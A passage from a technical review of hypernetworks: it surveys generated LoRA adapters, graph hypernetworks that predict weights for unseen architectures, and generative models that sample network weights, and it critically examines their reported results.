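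| Method, on a multi-subject knowledge test (MMLU-Redux) | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.99% | 1,079 | 8,226 |
| Three agents exchanging text | 71.50% | 4,825 | 36,450 |
| TFlow | 66.97% | 998 | 9,784 |

TFlow provided about two thirds of the benefit of the written messages on this test, with little more computation than one agent. Bao and colleagues report competitive accuracy on four of five tests and a larger gap on HumanEval+, a programming test. All three agents share the same base model, so the experiment does not show whether a hypernetwork could pass on information from a different or stronger model.

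Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vSFT*, update an agent several times while it works on one task:

1. The hypernetwork turns the agent's instructions and a few worked examples into an adapter, and the agent attempts the task.
2. If the attempt fails, a supervisor model examines the record of it and writes feedback. The feedback has two parts, a reflection on what went wrong and a skill that might help with other tasks. The supervisor may be the agent itself or a stronger model.
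3. A text memory stores the most recent pieces of feedback. The hypernetwork turns the instructions, the examples and this memory into a new adapter, which replaces the old one.
4. The agent tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

The hypernetwork was trained on attempts that had succeeded with the feedback in the prompt, and the adapted agent had to reproduce the same actions without the feedback. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, vSFT's success rate was 13.9% higher than Reflexion's on ALFWorld, a game about household chores, and 18.2% higher on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Reflexion is an earlier method that keeps the feedback in the prompt. This comparison is the most informative because both methods retry failed tasks using written feedback and differ mainly in where the feedback goes. vSFT also did better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, by 8.7% on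 ALFWorld and 4.8% on WebShop.

The agent's underlying weights never change in this loop, and each adapter is computed afresh from the text memory. Progress between attempts is therefore stored in the written feedback, which a person can read. Wen and colleagues also report that merging the adapters from many tasks gives a lasting adaptation that helps on new tasks.

### Adapters that mostly point the same way

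Converting a stream of documents soon produces thousands of adapters, which then need to be combined. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) first compares generated adapters with ones fine-tuned separately on the same SQuAD passages. The table gives the average size of the update, the average cosine between updates for different passages (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular), and the share of the collection's squared size that lies along its strongest direction.

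| Adapters | Size | Cosine | Strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma 2 2B | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the text, Gemma 2 2B | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned on questions, Gemma 2 2B | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| SHINE, Qwen3-8B | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the text, Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned on questions, Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

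The fine-tuned adapters for different passages are almost perpendicular, and having so little in common also makes it harder to train a hypernetwork to copy stored adapters. SHINE's adapters have the opposite problem, with nearly 90% of the update the same whatever the passage says. Part of this shared update is probably useful, because every adapter has to make the model answer from the stored document instead of replying that it has none, and the same change may do that each time. The part specific to a passage is also large. If each of SHINE's updates consists of a common part and an unrelated remainder, the remainder has a size of about 70, eight times that of a whole fine-tuned adapter.

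Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIK. The updates to two of the three tables and the input factor A of the third hardly varied between documents. CLIK-B therefore replaces these with ordinary trained weights shared by all documents, and the generator outputs only the third table's B. This reduces the output from 21.2 million numbers to 1.47 million. The average score fell from 30.0 to 26.4, with larger losses on questions that require combining several facts.

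Sometimes a hypernetwork outputs the same adapter for every input. To prevent this, Bao and colleagues add a penalty to TFlow's training when the adapters for successive questions point in similar or opposite directions.

Yang and colleagues' Latent Merger combines several documents before generating an adapter. Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE both compute an intermediate list of numbers, the latent, and decode it into A and B. Latent Merger averages the documents' latents, adds a correction from a small trained network and decodes the result into one adapter of the usual rank. With this adapter, the language model answered questions about the documents better than it did with methods that merge finished adapters.

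### Facts the base model already has, and facts that do not fit

When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the adapter has to override that knowledge. Zhong and colleagues tested this with passages that changed a well-known fact, for example by moving a famous landmark to another place. The table shows how often the model's answers followed the passage and how often they followed its earlier knowledge.

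| Method | Followed the passage | Followed earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 37.9% | 55.4% |
| SHINE | 39.0% | 43.0% |
| CLIK | 56.1% | 32.4% |
| Passage in the prompt | 84.7% | 11.9% |

A generated adapter is therefore a risky way to correct outdated knowledge, which is one of the main reasons to update a model. But it does little damage to the model's other knowledge, since the model with CLIK's adapter kept 96.4% of its accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions.

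SHINE also does poorly on long documents. Liu and colleagues lengthened the SQuAD passages by adding irrelevant ones. SHINE's score fell from 63.6 on the original passages to 53.4 at about 512 tokens, 44.5 at 1,000 and 37.5 at 2,000. With the text in the prompt, the score fell only from 86.8 to 84.9. SHINE had trained on texts of at most 1,150 tokens, so the longest passages also test it on lengths outside its training range. A version that processes long texts in chunks scored 32.7 on long documents from HotpotQA, compared with 27.0 with no document and 55.9 with the document in the prompt.

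Doc-to-LoRA appears to do much better. After training on texts of up to 256 tokens, it almost always recovered a four-digit number hidden in a 40,000-token document, although Gemma 2 can process only about 8,000 tokens at once. This shows that the hypernetwork can find one fact of a known kind in a long text. But a four-digit number is only about 13 bits of information, so the result is weak evidence about how many facts an adapter can hold.

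A CLIK adapter has more than enough space to store a document. A token from Qwen3's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a document of 2,048 tokens contains no more than about 35,000 bits. The adapter has about 340 million bits, nearly 10,000 times as many. The difficulty must therefore lie in writing facts in a form that the frozen model can retrieve to answer questions. The adapter's rank still matters for this. After 40% of its pretraining, SHINE gave the correct next token a typical probability of 67% with adapters of rank 4 and 76% with rank 8.

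Adding new information to an existing adapter is harder still. Zhong and colleagues tried this in a conversation about one document. They gave CLIK's generator the latest question and answer, along with the previous adapter in place of the starting values of its slots. The average SQuAD score was 25.2, compared with 46.3 when the original adapter stayed unchanged. The generator had never trained on adapters as input, and Zhong and colleagues also blame the ambiguity of the factors. Recomputing the adapter from the document and the whole conversation did work, with a score of 47.9, but the computation grows with every turn.

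## Graph hypernetworks that predict weights for unseen architectures

CLIK, SHINE and the other hypernetworks that write adapters each work with only one base model. A graph hypernetwork takes a target network's architecture as input and outputs a full set of weights for it. One trained graph hypernetwork can do this for many architectures, including ones designed after it was trained. Researchers hope to replace the early part of training, or even all of it, with a calculation that takes about a second.

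### From a design to a set of weights

A graph hypernetwork takes the target network's computational graph as input. Each node is an operation, such as a convolution, sum, pooling step or attention layer, and each edge shows data flowing from one operation to another. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 24 million weights, becomes a graph of 161 nodes. The graph contains no weights, unlike those used by graph metanetworks, which read trained networks and take their weights as edge features.

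GHN-2, the system that Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021) present in *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, fills in such a graph in three stages:

1. Every node v starts with a list h_v of 32 numbers, which encodes the type of operation and the shape of the weights it needs, for example a 3 by 3 convolution from 512 channels to 512 channels.
2. A graph network visits the nodes in the order in which data flows through them, and then in reverse order. At each node it computes

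   m_v = sum over neighbours u of MLP(h_u) + sum over more distant nodes u of MLP′(h_u) / s(u, v)

   h_v ← GRU(h_v, m_v)

   where s(u, v) is the number of steps between the two nodes, and the GRU is a small trained unit that mixes the old list with the new information. The terms for distant nodes help because these graphs are mostly long chains, along which information would otherwise travel slowly.
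3. A decoder turns each node's final list into a block of 64 × 64 × 16 × 16 numbers (output channels, input channels, filter height and filter width). It cuts or copies the block to the size that the node needs, then rescales the result so that signals neither explode nor die out as they pass through the layers.

GHN-2 has 2.3 million weights, about a tenth as many as the ResNet-50 it can fill in.

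### Training on architectures instead of checkpoints

An obvious way to train such a system would be to collect thousands of architectures with their trained weights and teach the hypernetwork to reproduce them. That would need thousands of full training runs, some of them lasting several GPU-days. Graph hypernetworks avoid this, as other hypernetworks do, by training through the target. With M architectures and N labelled images, the objective is:

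minimise over θ: (1/NM) Σ_j Σ_a L( f_a(x_j; H(a; θ)), y_j )

The hypernetwork H has weights θ and predicts weights H(a; θ) for architecture a. The network f_a uses the predicted weights to classify image x_j, and L measures the error against the correct label y_j. At each step, H predicts weights for a handful of architectures, which all classify the same batch of images. Their combined error is used to update θ, and the predicted weights are discarded.

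This procedure uses no trained checkpoints. The largest later system drew 16 architectures for each batch of 128 images and made 75 passes over 1.28 million images. That makes about 12 million draws from a collection of a million architectures, so each architecture came up about a dozen times, each time with a single batch of images.

### From architecture search to DeepNets-1M

Zhang, Ren and Urtasun introduced graph hypernetworks in 2018 for architecture search, in which a program looks for the best network design. Training every candidate takes too much computation, so their system predicted each candidate's weights and ranked the candidates by how well they did with those weights. The weights only had to be good enough for ranking. According to Knyazev and colleagues, the method handled small graphs of about 50 nodes, and extending it directly to ordinary convolutions would have required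 a decoder with about 4 billion weights.

Knyazev and colleagues aimed to predict weights that work well without further training. They built DeepNets-1M, which contains a million randomly generated training architectures with up to about 3 million weights each, plus separate test sets. Some test architectures were generated the same way as the training ones. Others are wider, deeper or more densely connected, or lack batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals using the statistics of the current batch of images. The test architectures also include ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer.

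Training on 1,000 architectures instead of a million lowered accuracy on new architectures of the same kind only from 66.9% to 65.1%, and on the unusual ones from 56.8% to 52.5%. Training on eight architectures per batch of images instead of one had a much larger effect, raising accuracy from 54.3% to 66.9%.

### Predicted weights used as they are

The first claim about these systems is that the weights they predict work without any training. GHN-2 reached the following average accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last two columns give the accuracies of the same architectures trained from a random start with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

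| Test architectures | GHN-2, no training | SGD, 2,500 steps | SGD, 25,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training set | 66.9 | 69.2 | 88.5 |
| Wider | 64.0 | 71.2 | 88.9 |
| Deeper | 60.5 | 56.7 | 84.5 |
| More densely connected | 65.8 | 67.8 | 87.3 |
| No batch normalisation | 36.8 | 29.0 | 45.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Small vision transformer | 11.4 | 52.5 | 75.7 |

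A prediction from GHN-2 therefore matches the accuracy of about 2,500 training steps, a tenth of the full run, and takes under a second even on a CPU. Much of that accuracy depends on the connections between operations, since a version of GHN-2 that received the list of operations without the edges averaged only 42.2%. The scores for networks with batch normalisation are slightly inflated because Knyazev and colleagues computed the normalisation statistics from batches of 64 test images. They did this because GHN-2 does not predict the running averages that such networks normally use at test time.

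On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, networks with weights predicted by GHN-2 were about as accurate as networks trained for 5,000 steps of SGD, out of a million in full training. The correct class was among their five best guesses 27.2% of the time on average, compared with 25.6% after 5,000 steps of SGD. Predicting the weights took 0.3 seconds on a GPU, while the SGD steps took about 2,000 seconds. With predicted weights, ResNet-50 had the correct class among its five best guesses 5.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% after full training.

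Knyazev, Hwang and Lacoste-Julien (2023) introduced the successor, GHN-3, in *Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?* They replaced the node-by-node graph network with a transformer that updates all nodes at once. Its attention scores include a learned term for the distance between two nodes in each direction, which gives the transformer information about the graph's structure. They also added a penalty on large predicted weights. The new design made it possible to train a hypernetwork with 654 million weights, more than 25 times as many as ResNet-50.

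On 900 test architectures from DeepNets-1M, GHN-3's weights classified 27.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly on the first guess, compared with 10.3% for GHN-2. Training from random weights for one epoch (a full pass through the data, about 10,000 steps) gave 15.1%. GHN-3 did much worse on networks that people actually use. Its weights averaged 1.7% on the 74 image classifiers that come with PyTorch, a widely used software library, while the fully trained versions average 76.3%. Only nine of the 74 scored above 1%, nearly all of them relatives of ResNet, and the best reached 22.6%. The other 65 were close to the 0.1% that random guessing would give.

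The predicted weights are also no longer much use for ranking candidate architectures, which was Zhang, Ren and Urtasun's purpose. For the 74 PyTorch networks, Kendall's τ between accuracy with the predicted weights and accuracy after full training was −0.06, so the ranking is essentially random. Ranking by accuracy after one epoch of real training is hardly better, at 0.07. The vectors that GHN-2 computes for an architecture's nodes were more useful. Knyazev and colleagues averaged them for each architecture, fitted a simple predictor of accuracy to the averages, and trained the architecture with the highest predicted accuracy from scratch. It reached 97.26% on CIFAR-10, which they consider competitive with methods built for architecture search.

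### Predicted weights as a starting point

The second, more modest claim is that training goes faster from predicted weights than from random ones. It took two attempts to establish. The GHN-2 paper reported that ResNet-50, starting from weights that GHN-2 had predicted for ImageNet, reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on only 1,000 labelled images, compared with 41.0% from a random start. When Knyazev and colleagues repeated this test in 2023, retuning the settings for each method, the random start gave 61.6% and GHN-2 gave 61.8%. On ImageNet itself, GHN-2's weights were a worse start than random ones.

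GHN-3 does help, as its ImageNet accuracies show.

| Network | Starting weights | 1 epoch | 45 epochs | 90 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 20.6 | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| ResNet-50 | GHN-2 | 12.8 | 66.5 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 | GHN-3 | 35.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| ResNet-152 | Random | 19.7 | 70.5 | 78.2 |
| ResNet-152 | GHN-2 | 13.9 | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-152 | GHN-3 | 34.3 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
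| Swin-T, a vision transformer | Random | 18.4 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Swin-T, a vision transformer | GHN-2 | 15.8 | 70.3 | 75.8 |
| Swin-T, a vision transformer | GHN-3 | 27.1 | 73.7 | 76.4 |

Networks that start from GHN-3's weights have a large lead over randomly initialized ones after one epoch, but the lead is mostly gone after 90. Knyazev and colleagues list as a limitation that reaching the best known accuracy takes about as many epochs from GHN-3's weights as from random ones. The lead at 45 epochs may also be partly due to the learning rate. For the ResNets, they tried three rates with the predicted weights but only the standard rate with random weights, and lower rates tend to give better results in the middle of a run.

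The number of training steps GHN-3 saves therefore depends on when training stops. The ten PyTorch networks that did best from its weights reached 30.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps, while the ten that did best from random weights reached 25.9% after 10,000. Across all 74 networks, 1,000 steps from GHN-3's weights gave 8.3%, compared with 17.4% for a full epoch from random weights. When both were trained for a full epoch, starting from GHN-3's weights gave higher accuracy on 55 of the 74 networks, by 12.3 points on average, and lower accuracy on the rest, by 4.2 points on average.

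The comparison with ImageNet training is similar when the weights are transferred to a different task. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labelled images, ResNet-50 reached 72.9% with GHN-3's predicted weights, slightly below the 74.0% it reached after one epoch of real ImageNet training. Full training gave 88.7%. For the two other networks in this test, one epoch of training beat the predicted weights by at least 10 points.

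The computation needed to train the hypernetwork itself must be weighed against these savings. The largest GHN-3 trained for 7.1 days on eight GPUs, as much computation as about 35 complete trainings of ResNet-50. Knyazev and colleagues respond that they needed to do this only once and have released the result for anyone to use. That is a fair argument for people who want a rough network quickly, for example to compare designs on a small budget, but people who intend to train a network to completion gain little from the hypernetwork.

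### Designs unlike the training set

Some of GHN-3's failures come from small differences between an architecture and those GHN-3 was trained on. The vision transformers in PyTorch classify images from a special extra token, while those in DeepNets-1M average over the whole image. For ViT-B/16, one epoch of training from GHN-3's weights gave 8.5% accuracy, against 11.1% from random weights. With averaging instead of the token, GHN-3's weights gave 11.5% and random ones 9.9%. EfficientNet-B0 uses a smooth activation function, SiLU, in a type of layer where the training architectures have only ReLU. GHN-3's weights gave accuracy 2.5 points lower than random ones on this network, but 8.7 points higher with ReLU in place of SiLU.

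Knyazev and colleagues suggest adding such features to the training set, but this would presumably work only for features that someone thinks to add. Newer designs also contain layers that the hypernetwork cannot represent. GHN-3 leaves those layers at their usual random values in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022.

Larger size alone lowers accuracy less than an unfamiliar design does. GHN-2 was trained on architectures with at most about 3 million weights, yet on CIFAR-10 the accuracy of its predicted weights fell only 3 points for wide networks with 39 to 101 million. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 27.2% to 19.4%.

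### Copied blocks and what they cost

A graph hypernetwork can fill a weight table much larger than its decoder's output only by repeating that output. GHN-2's decoder produces a block covering 64 by 64 channels, so a table of 1,024 by 1,024 weights consists of 256 copies of one block, with only 4,096 distinct weights out of 1,048,576. The largest GHN-3 has a block of 384 by 384, which still leaves about 86% of such a table as copies.

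Copying also creates identical neurons. In the table filled by GHN-2, neurons 1, 65, 129 and so on have the same incoming weights, so they compute the same thing. If the biases and the next table repeat in the same pattern, these neurons also have the same outgoing weights, and gradient descent changes all of them by the same amount at every step. A layer of 1,024 neurons would then behave like one of 64 throughout training. Knyazev and colleagues prevent this by adding a tiny amount of random noise to every predicted weight before training.

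GHN-2 and GHN-3 also predict similar weights for different networks. Knyazev and colleagues collected weight tables of the same shape from the PyTorch networks and measured the average cosine distance between them, which is 0 when two tables point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. For tables of 1,024 by 1,024, the distance was 0.895 among networks trained in the ordinary way, 0.095 among GHN-3's predictions and 0.070 among GHN-2's. For one shape common in first layers, the distance among GHN-3's predictions was 0.0002, so it gives nearly every network the same first layer. Some similarity might be sensible because first layers tend to learn similar edge detectors, but the distance among ordinarily trained networks was 0.388 for that shape.

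As a result, combining several predicted networks helps little. Three ResNet-type classifiers with weights predicted by GHN-3 scored 19.9%, 18.9% and 18.6%, and averaging their outputs gave 21.1%. Three networks each trained for one epoch from random weights scored 20.5% or less alone and 27.5% together.

### LoGAH and GPT-2

Zhou, Knyazev and colleagues (2024) removed the copying in *LoGAH*. Their decoder outputs two thin tables, A and B, for each node and multiplies them to get the full table, W = AB. LoRA adapters use the same arithmetic, but to produce a correction to existing weights. The smallest LoGAH has 2.5 million weights and can fill tables up to 2,048 channels wide. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a decoder of the GHN-3 type would need about 100 billion weights to do this without copies.

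The low rank is also a restriction. The smallest LoGAH works at rank 32, so its tables can respond to only 32 independent directions in their input. That is fewer than GHN-3's repeated block allows, and a random table of 1,280 by 1,280 responds to all 1,280. But LoGAH's neurons all differ, so training can make them more distinct. LoGAH's weights were also more diverse than GHN-3's, though much less diverse than those of trained networks. Among the layers of a small vision transformer, the average cosine distance was 0.29 for a medium-sized GHN-3, 0.44 for a LoGAH of similar size and 0.65 after ordinary training.

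Zhou and colleagues trained LoGAH on 1,000 small variants of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each with at most 30 million weights. They then used LoGAH to predict initial weights for GPT-2-Large, which has 774 million, and trained that model for 100 epochs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They evaluated it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens under the model's predictions, so lower is better.

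| Starting weights | GPT-2-Medium (345 million) | GPT-2-Large (774 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.32 | 32.41 |
| LoGAH-Tiny (2.5 million weights) | 18.79 | 27.18 |
| LoGAH-Small (21.4 million weights) | 19.89 | 24.08 |

LoGAH, trained only on small models, evidently produced useful weights for a model 26 times as large as the largest of them, but how useful is harder to tell. In the random-start runs the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which suggests that these runs fell far short of what a 774-million-weight network can do. All runs used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is very low for training from scratch and may have held back the random-start runs in particular. The paper does not compare the results with the GPT-2 weights that OpenAI released, or give the perplexity of LoGAH's weights before training.

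The results on images are mixed. After 30 epochs on ImageNet, a vision transformer with 86 million weights reached 63.7% accuracy when it started from the best LoGAH's weights, 63.6% from random weights and 63.9% from a standard alternative to random weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best LoGAH led 63.5% to 57.0%. But when Zhou and colleagues varied the number of architectures per batch for the two smallest LoGAHs, four of the six combinations ended below the random start.

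In 2023, GHN-3 copied blocks to produce starting weights for a vision transformer with more than 1.2 billion parameters. Neither LoGAH, which reached 774 million, nor the more recent work on compressed networks went beyond that size. After one epoch of training on ImageNet, the transformer scored 17.4%, against 16.5% from a random start, and scores varied between runs by about half a percentage point. Knyazev and colleagues stopped there because of the computation involved, so it is unknown whether the small lead would have lasted.

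### Weights for quantized networks

Phones and other small devices often run quantized networks, which store each weight and each signal in 8 bits or fewer instead of 32. This rounding can greatly reduce a network's accuracy, and *Starting Positions Matter* (Yun and Wong, 2025) shows that the loss depends on the random weights training started from. With one common initialization scheme, a small classifier reached 79.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but fell to 55.6% when rounded to 8 bits. With another scheme, it reached 76.6% and fell only to 74.2%.

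Yun and Wong trained GHN-2 further on 250,000 convolutional networks suited to mobile devices, each with at most 10 million weights, and rounded the weights it predicted for new networks. On test networks deeper than those in training, accuracy was 68.1% at full precision, 67.9% at 8 bits, 30.7% at 4 bits and 10.4%, about chance level, at 2 bits. They then trained the hypernetwork again with rounding included in the target network's computation, so that it learned to predict weights that work better after rounding. Accuracy rose to 50.3% at 4 bits and 23.1% at 2 bits.

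The copying that reduces diversity may help with rounding. Rounding uses one scale for a whole table, and it does most damage when some channels have much larger weights than others. Copied channels have the same range. Yun and Wong suggest this is the likely reason the 8-bit networks lost almost nothing, but they didn't test it.

Despite the paper's title, all these scores are for predicted weights used without further training. Yun and Wong leave training a quantized network starting from those weights to future work.

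## Generative models that sample new weights from trained ones

A generative model of weights learns from a collection of trained checkpoints, unlike a graph hypernetwork. The networks it samples are meant to work without any training on the task. Critics doubt that the sampled weights are new, because a generator can score well by reproducing the checkpoints it learned from.

### From a collection of checkpoints to a new network

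Most systems follow some version of this recipe:

1. Collect trained networks, usually with the same architecture.
2. If the networks come from separate training runs, align their hidden neurons.
3. Compress each network into a short list of numbers, called a code, because few generators can output millions of weights directly.
4. Train a generative model on the codes.
5. Turn random noise into a new code, decode it into weights, and test the network as it is.

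Several kinds of generative model can fill step 4. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a corrupted example in many small steps. An autoregressive model writes the weights one piece at a time, as a language model writes text. Two recent systems use flow matching, which draws a straight line from a random point z₀ to a trained code z₁:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁, for t from 0 to 1

A network v receives the point z_t and the time t, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the direction of the line:

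loss = average of ‖ v(z_t, t) − (z₁ − z₀) ‖²

For a single weight with z₀ = 1 and z₁ = 3, the halfway point is 2 and the correct output is the direction z₁ − z₀, which is also 2. A line from −1 to 5 also passes through 2 halfway, but its direction is 6. If the two lines are equally likely, the best output is the average of their directions, 4. To generate a code, the system starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until t = 1.

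If v fitted this objective perfectly on a finite collection, it would carry almost every noise sample to one of the trained codes, and so would just copy existing checkpoints. Any new weights must therefore come from an imperfect fit. Image generators have the same objective and still produce new pictures, so only experiments can show whether a weight generator copies its training checkpoints.

The compression can also limit how novel the sampled networks are. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the collection varies most and records each network's position along them. A hundred networks vary along at most 99 such directions, however many weights they have. Decoding therefore gives a weighted sum of the trained networks, with coefficients that add up to 1, though some may be negative. From two networks with weights (1, 4) and (3, 0), PCA can produce (2, 2) or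 (4, −2), but never (2, 3).

### The first generators

Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) later tested four of the early systems in *Generative Modeling of Weights*. In 2022, Schürholt and colleagues turned their autoencoder of network weights into a generator by fitting a smooth probability distribution to the codes of the best networks, sampling from it and decoding the samples into new weights.

The same year, Peebles and colleagues introduced G.pt, a diffusion model that takes a network's current weights and a target loss and outputs new weights that should reach that loss. They trained it on millions of checkpoints, each labelled with its loss, from tens of thousands of training runs. Given random weights and a request for the lowest loss, it can produce a working classifier of handwritten digits in one step. This comes close to replacing training, but only for a small, fixed architecture.

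HyperDiffusion (2023) generates small networks that each store one 3D shape, such as an airplane. For p-diff (2024), Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier until it stopped improving, then continued for one more epoch and saved 300 checkpoints at consecutive steps. They trained a diffusion model on these checkpoints, and the networks it generated were slightly more accurate than the saved ones. In the main experiment, it generated only the last two normalisation layers of a ResNet-18, about 2,000 of its 11 million weights.

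### Copies and averages

Earlier evaluations had mostly checked whether the generated networks performed well. Zeng and colleagues tested in three steps whether these networks differed from the training checkpoints.

The researchers first found the training checkpoint closest to each generated network, measured by the straight-line distance between their weights. For G.pt, whose training included networks with reordered neurons, they searched every possible ordering. For comparison, they measured how far each training checkpoint was from its nearest neighbour in the collection. They also counted how often a network and its nearest checkpoint made the same prediction.

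| Method | Distance to nearest checkpoint, generated | Distance to nearest checkpoint, training | Same predictions, generated | Same predictions, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schürholt's autoencoder | 8.1 | 50.0 | 98.5% | 75.6% |
| G.pt | 2.3 | 3.6 | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| HyperDiffusion | 7.0 | 109.5 | not applicable | not applicable |
| p-diff | 5.4 | 0.3 | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The evidence of copying is clearest for HyperDiffusion. No two training networks were closer than a distance of 50, yet 94.4% of the generated networks were within 10 of a training network, and their airplanes differed from the originals only in small details. Zeng and colleagues drew 20,000 samples, which reproduced all but 129 of the 2,749 training checkpoints. The evidence that G.pt copies is weaker, because its networks are only moderately closer to the training collection than separately trained networks are to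 each other. Their shared predictions add little evidence, since two classifiers that are each 94.5% accurate must agree at least 89% of the time.

The distances for p-diff are weak evidence against copying, because its training checkpoints are consecutive steps of one run and each has an almost identical neighbour. When the same classifier was trained 20 times from different random starts, the networks were about 44 from their nearest neighbours, compared with 5.4 for p-diff's output.

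Zeng and colleagues then measured the similarity of two classifiers as the number of test examples that both get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If one classifier fails on photographs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another on 3, 4 and 5, their similarity is 2/5. A generated network counts as more novel when its highest similarity to any training checkpoint is lower. For the 3D shapes, they used a distance between surfaces instead.

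Novelty alone is easy to get, since random weights make very unusual mistakes. In the last step, Zeng and colleagues therefore compared the generators with a trivial method, adding random noise to the training checkpoints. For each generator, they chose the amount of noise that gave about the same novelty, then compared performance. Adding noise performed as well as or better than G.pt and the autoencoder, and did not differ significantly from HyperDiffusion.

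Only p-diff beat added noise. The weights it generated clustered around the average of its training weights, and averaging several checkpoints from one run is known to improve accuracy slightly. Zeng and colleagues matched p-diff's accuracy and novelty both by averaging 16 randomly chosen checkpoints and by sampling each weight independently from a bell curve fitted to its values in the collection.

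Zeng and colleagues tried the usual remedies for copying in image generators, including shorter training, larger and smaller generators, dropout and added noise, but these did not help. A G.pt with fewer layers produced networks as far from the collection as a separately trained network, but their accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6%. Adding even one reordered version of each network to HyperDiffusion's training data stopped it from producing recognisable shapes.

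The amount of data does not fully explain why weight generators copy their training examples. A standard image diffusion model trained on 2,749 flower photographs, as many examples as HyperDiffusion had, produced new flowers, though it copied when trained on only 100 or 500. Zeng and colleagues estimate that collections of weights vary in many more independent ways than collections of images do, but they say it is unclear whether this causes the copying. The weight generators were also large for their data, with 5 to 31 times as many weights as there were numbers in their training collections.

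Zeng and colleagues note that other methods may memorize less. They tested each of the four methods mainly in one setting, so their results do not rule out a generator that learns more from a better collection of trained weights.

### Separately trained networks

In *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), Gupta, Biggs and colleagues avoided near-identical checkpoints by training 100 networks from different random starts for each generator and keeping only the final weights. They aligned the networks, compressed the larger ones with PCA and fitted a flow-matching model that generates all of the target network's weights. Generated networks with batch normalisation need a pass over some training data to recompute their activation statistics, but no gradient steps.

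Alignment matters mostly when the flow model is small. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The small flow models have hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the large ones have hidden layers of 384 to 1,024.

| Target network and data | Trained networks | Large flow model, aligned | Small flow model, aligned | Small flow model, not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 96.32 | 96.17 | 57.80 | 25.54 |
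| Fully connected, clothing pictures | 89.24 | 89.10 | 77.76 | 53.35 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 83.30 | 82.99 | 43.13 | 12.67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.45 | 93.55 | 29.92 | 21.93 |

The largest network generated was a BERT text model with 118 million weights that predicts review ratings. The generated networks' predictions had a correlation of 0.791 with the true ratings, compared with 0.790 for the trained networks. Training a flow model takes about ten minutes and sampling a network takes seconds, whereas the diffusion systems can take hours. These times exclude the 100 training runs that produced the trained networks.

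Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 classifiers on another set of photographs for five epochs. The generated networks reached 84.63% accuracy, about the same as the original trained networks (84.61%) and far above networks that started from random weights (51.35%). In this test, a user who already had one of the trained networks would have gained almost no accuracy by generating a new one.

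Gupta and colleagues also measured novelty on the digit classifiers by comparing mistakes, as Zeng and colleagues had. The generated networks differed from the training networks, but on a chart of accuracy against similarity they overlapped with training networks to which the researchers had added a small amount of noise. Gupta and colleagues reply that the generated networks also make different mistakes from the noisy ones, so they are not simply noisy copies. This addresses the concern about copying, but it doesn't show that the generator offers a better combination of accuracy and novelty than adding noise does.

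Each generator covers one architecture and one task. Gupta and colleagues tried to cover several tasks and architectures with one generator, but wrote that the results did not seem promising.

### Writing weights as a sequence of tokens

*Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation* (Soro, Andreis and colleagues, 2026) presents a single generator intended to cover many tasks and architectures. The system cuts a network's weights into chunks, and an autoencoder replaces each chunk with a few tokens from a learned vocabulary. A transformer then learns to predict the tokens in order, using a description of the architecture and an encoding of five example images per class to specify the network. The autoencoder's decoder turns the predicted tokens back into weights.

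Soro and colleagues trained a generator on 19 image classifiers from five architecture families, with 0.27 to 27 million weights. Each classifier was trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, giving 38 networks. The CIFAR-10 networks it generated averaged 93.73% accuracy, compared with 93.74% for the originals. Memorization could explain this result. The autoencoder encodes about 256,000 weights as 64 tokens. If its vocabulary has 1,024 entries, as in the group's vision transformer experiments, those tokens hold 640 bits, or one bit for every 400 weights. The decoder must supply almost everything else from what it learned about the 38 networks. Soro and colleagues describe this as generation within the training distribution.

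Soro and colleagues' tests outside that distribution are more informative. They used a generator trained on ResNets with four to eight blocks per stage to produce weights for five designs, then tested the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 without further training.

| Network | Within the range of the training designs? | Accuracy of generated weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | Yes | 92.93% |
| ResNet-44 | Yes | 92.34% |
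| ResNet-20 | No | 64.55% |
| ResNet-56 | No | 45.90% |
| ResNet-110 | No | 47.23% |

Accuracy of 46% to 65% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the generator carried something over to new depths. But ResNet-56 has only one more block per stage than the deepest training design, and accuracy still fell by half. Soro and colleagues compare their weights with random weights and with weights trained on CIFAR-100, but not with blocks copied from the closest trained network, which would be a useful baseline.

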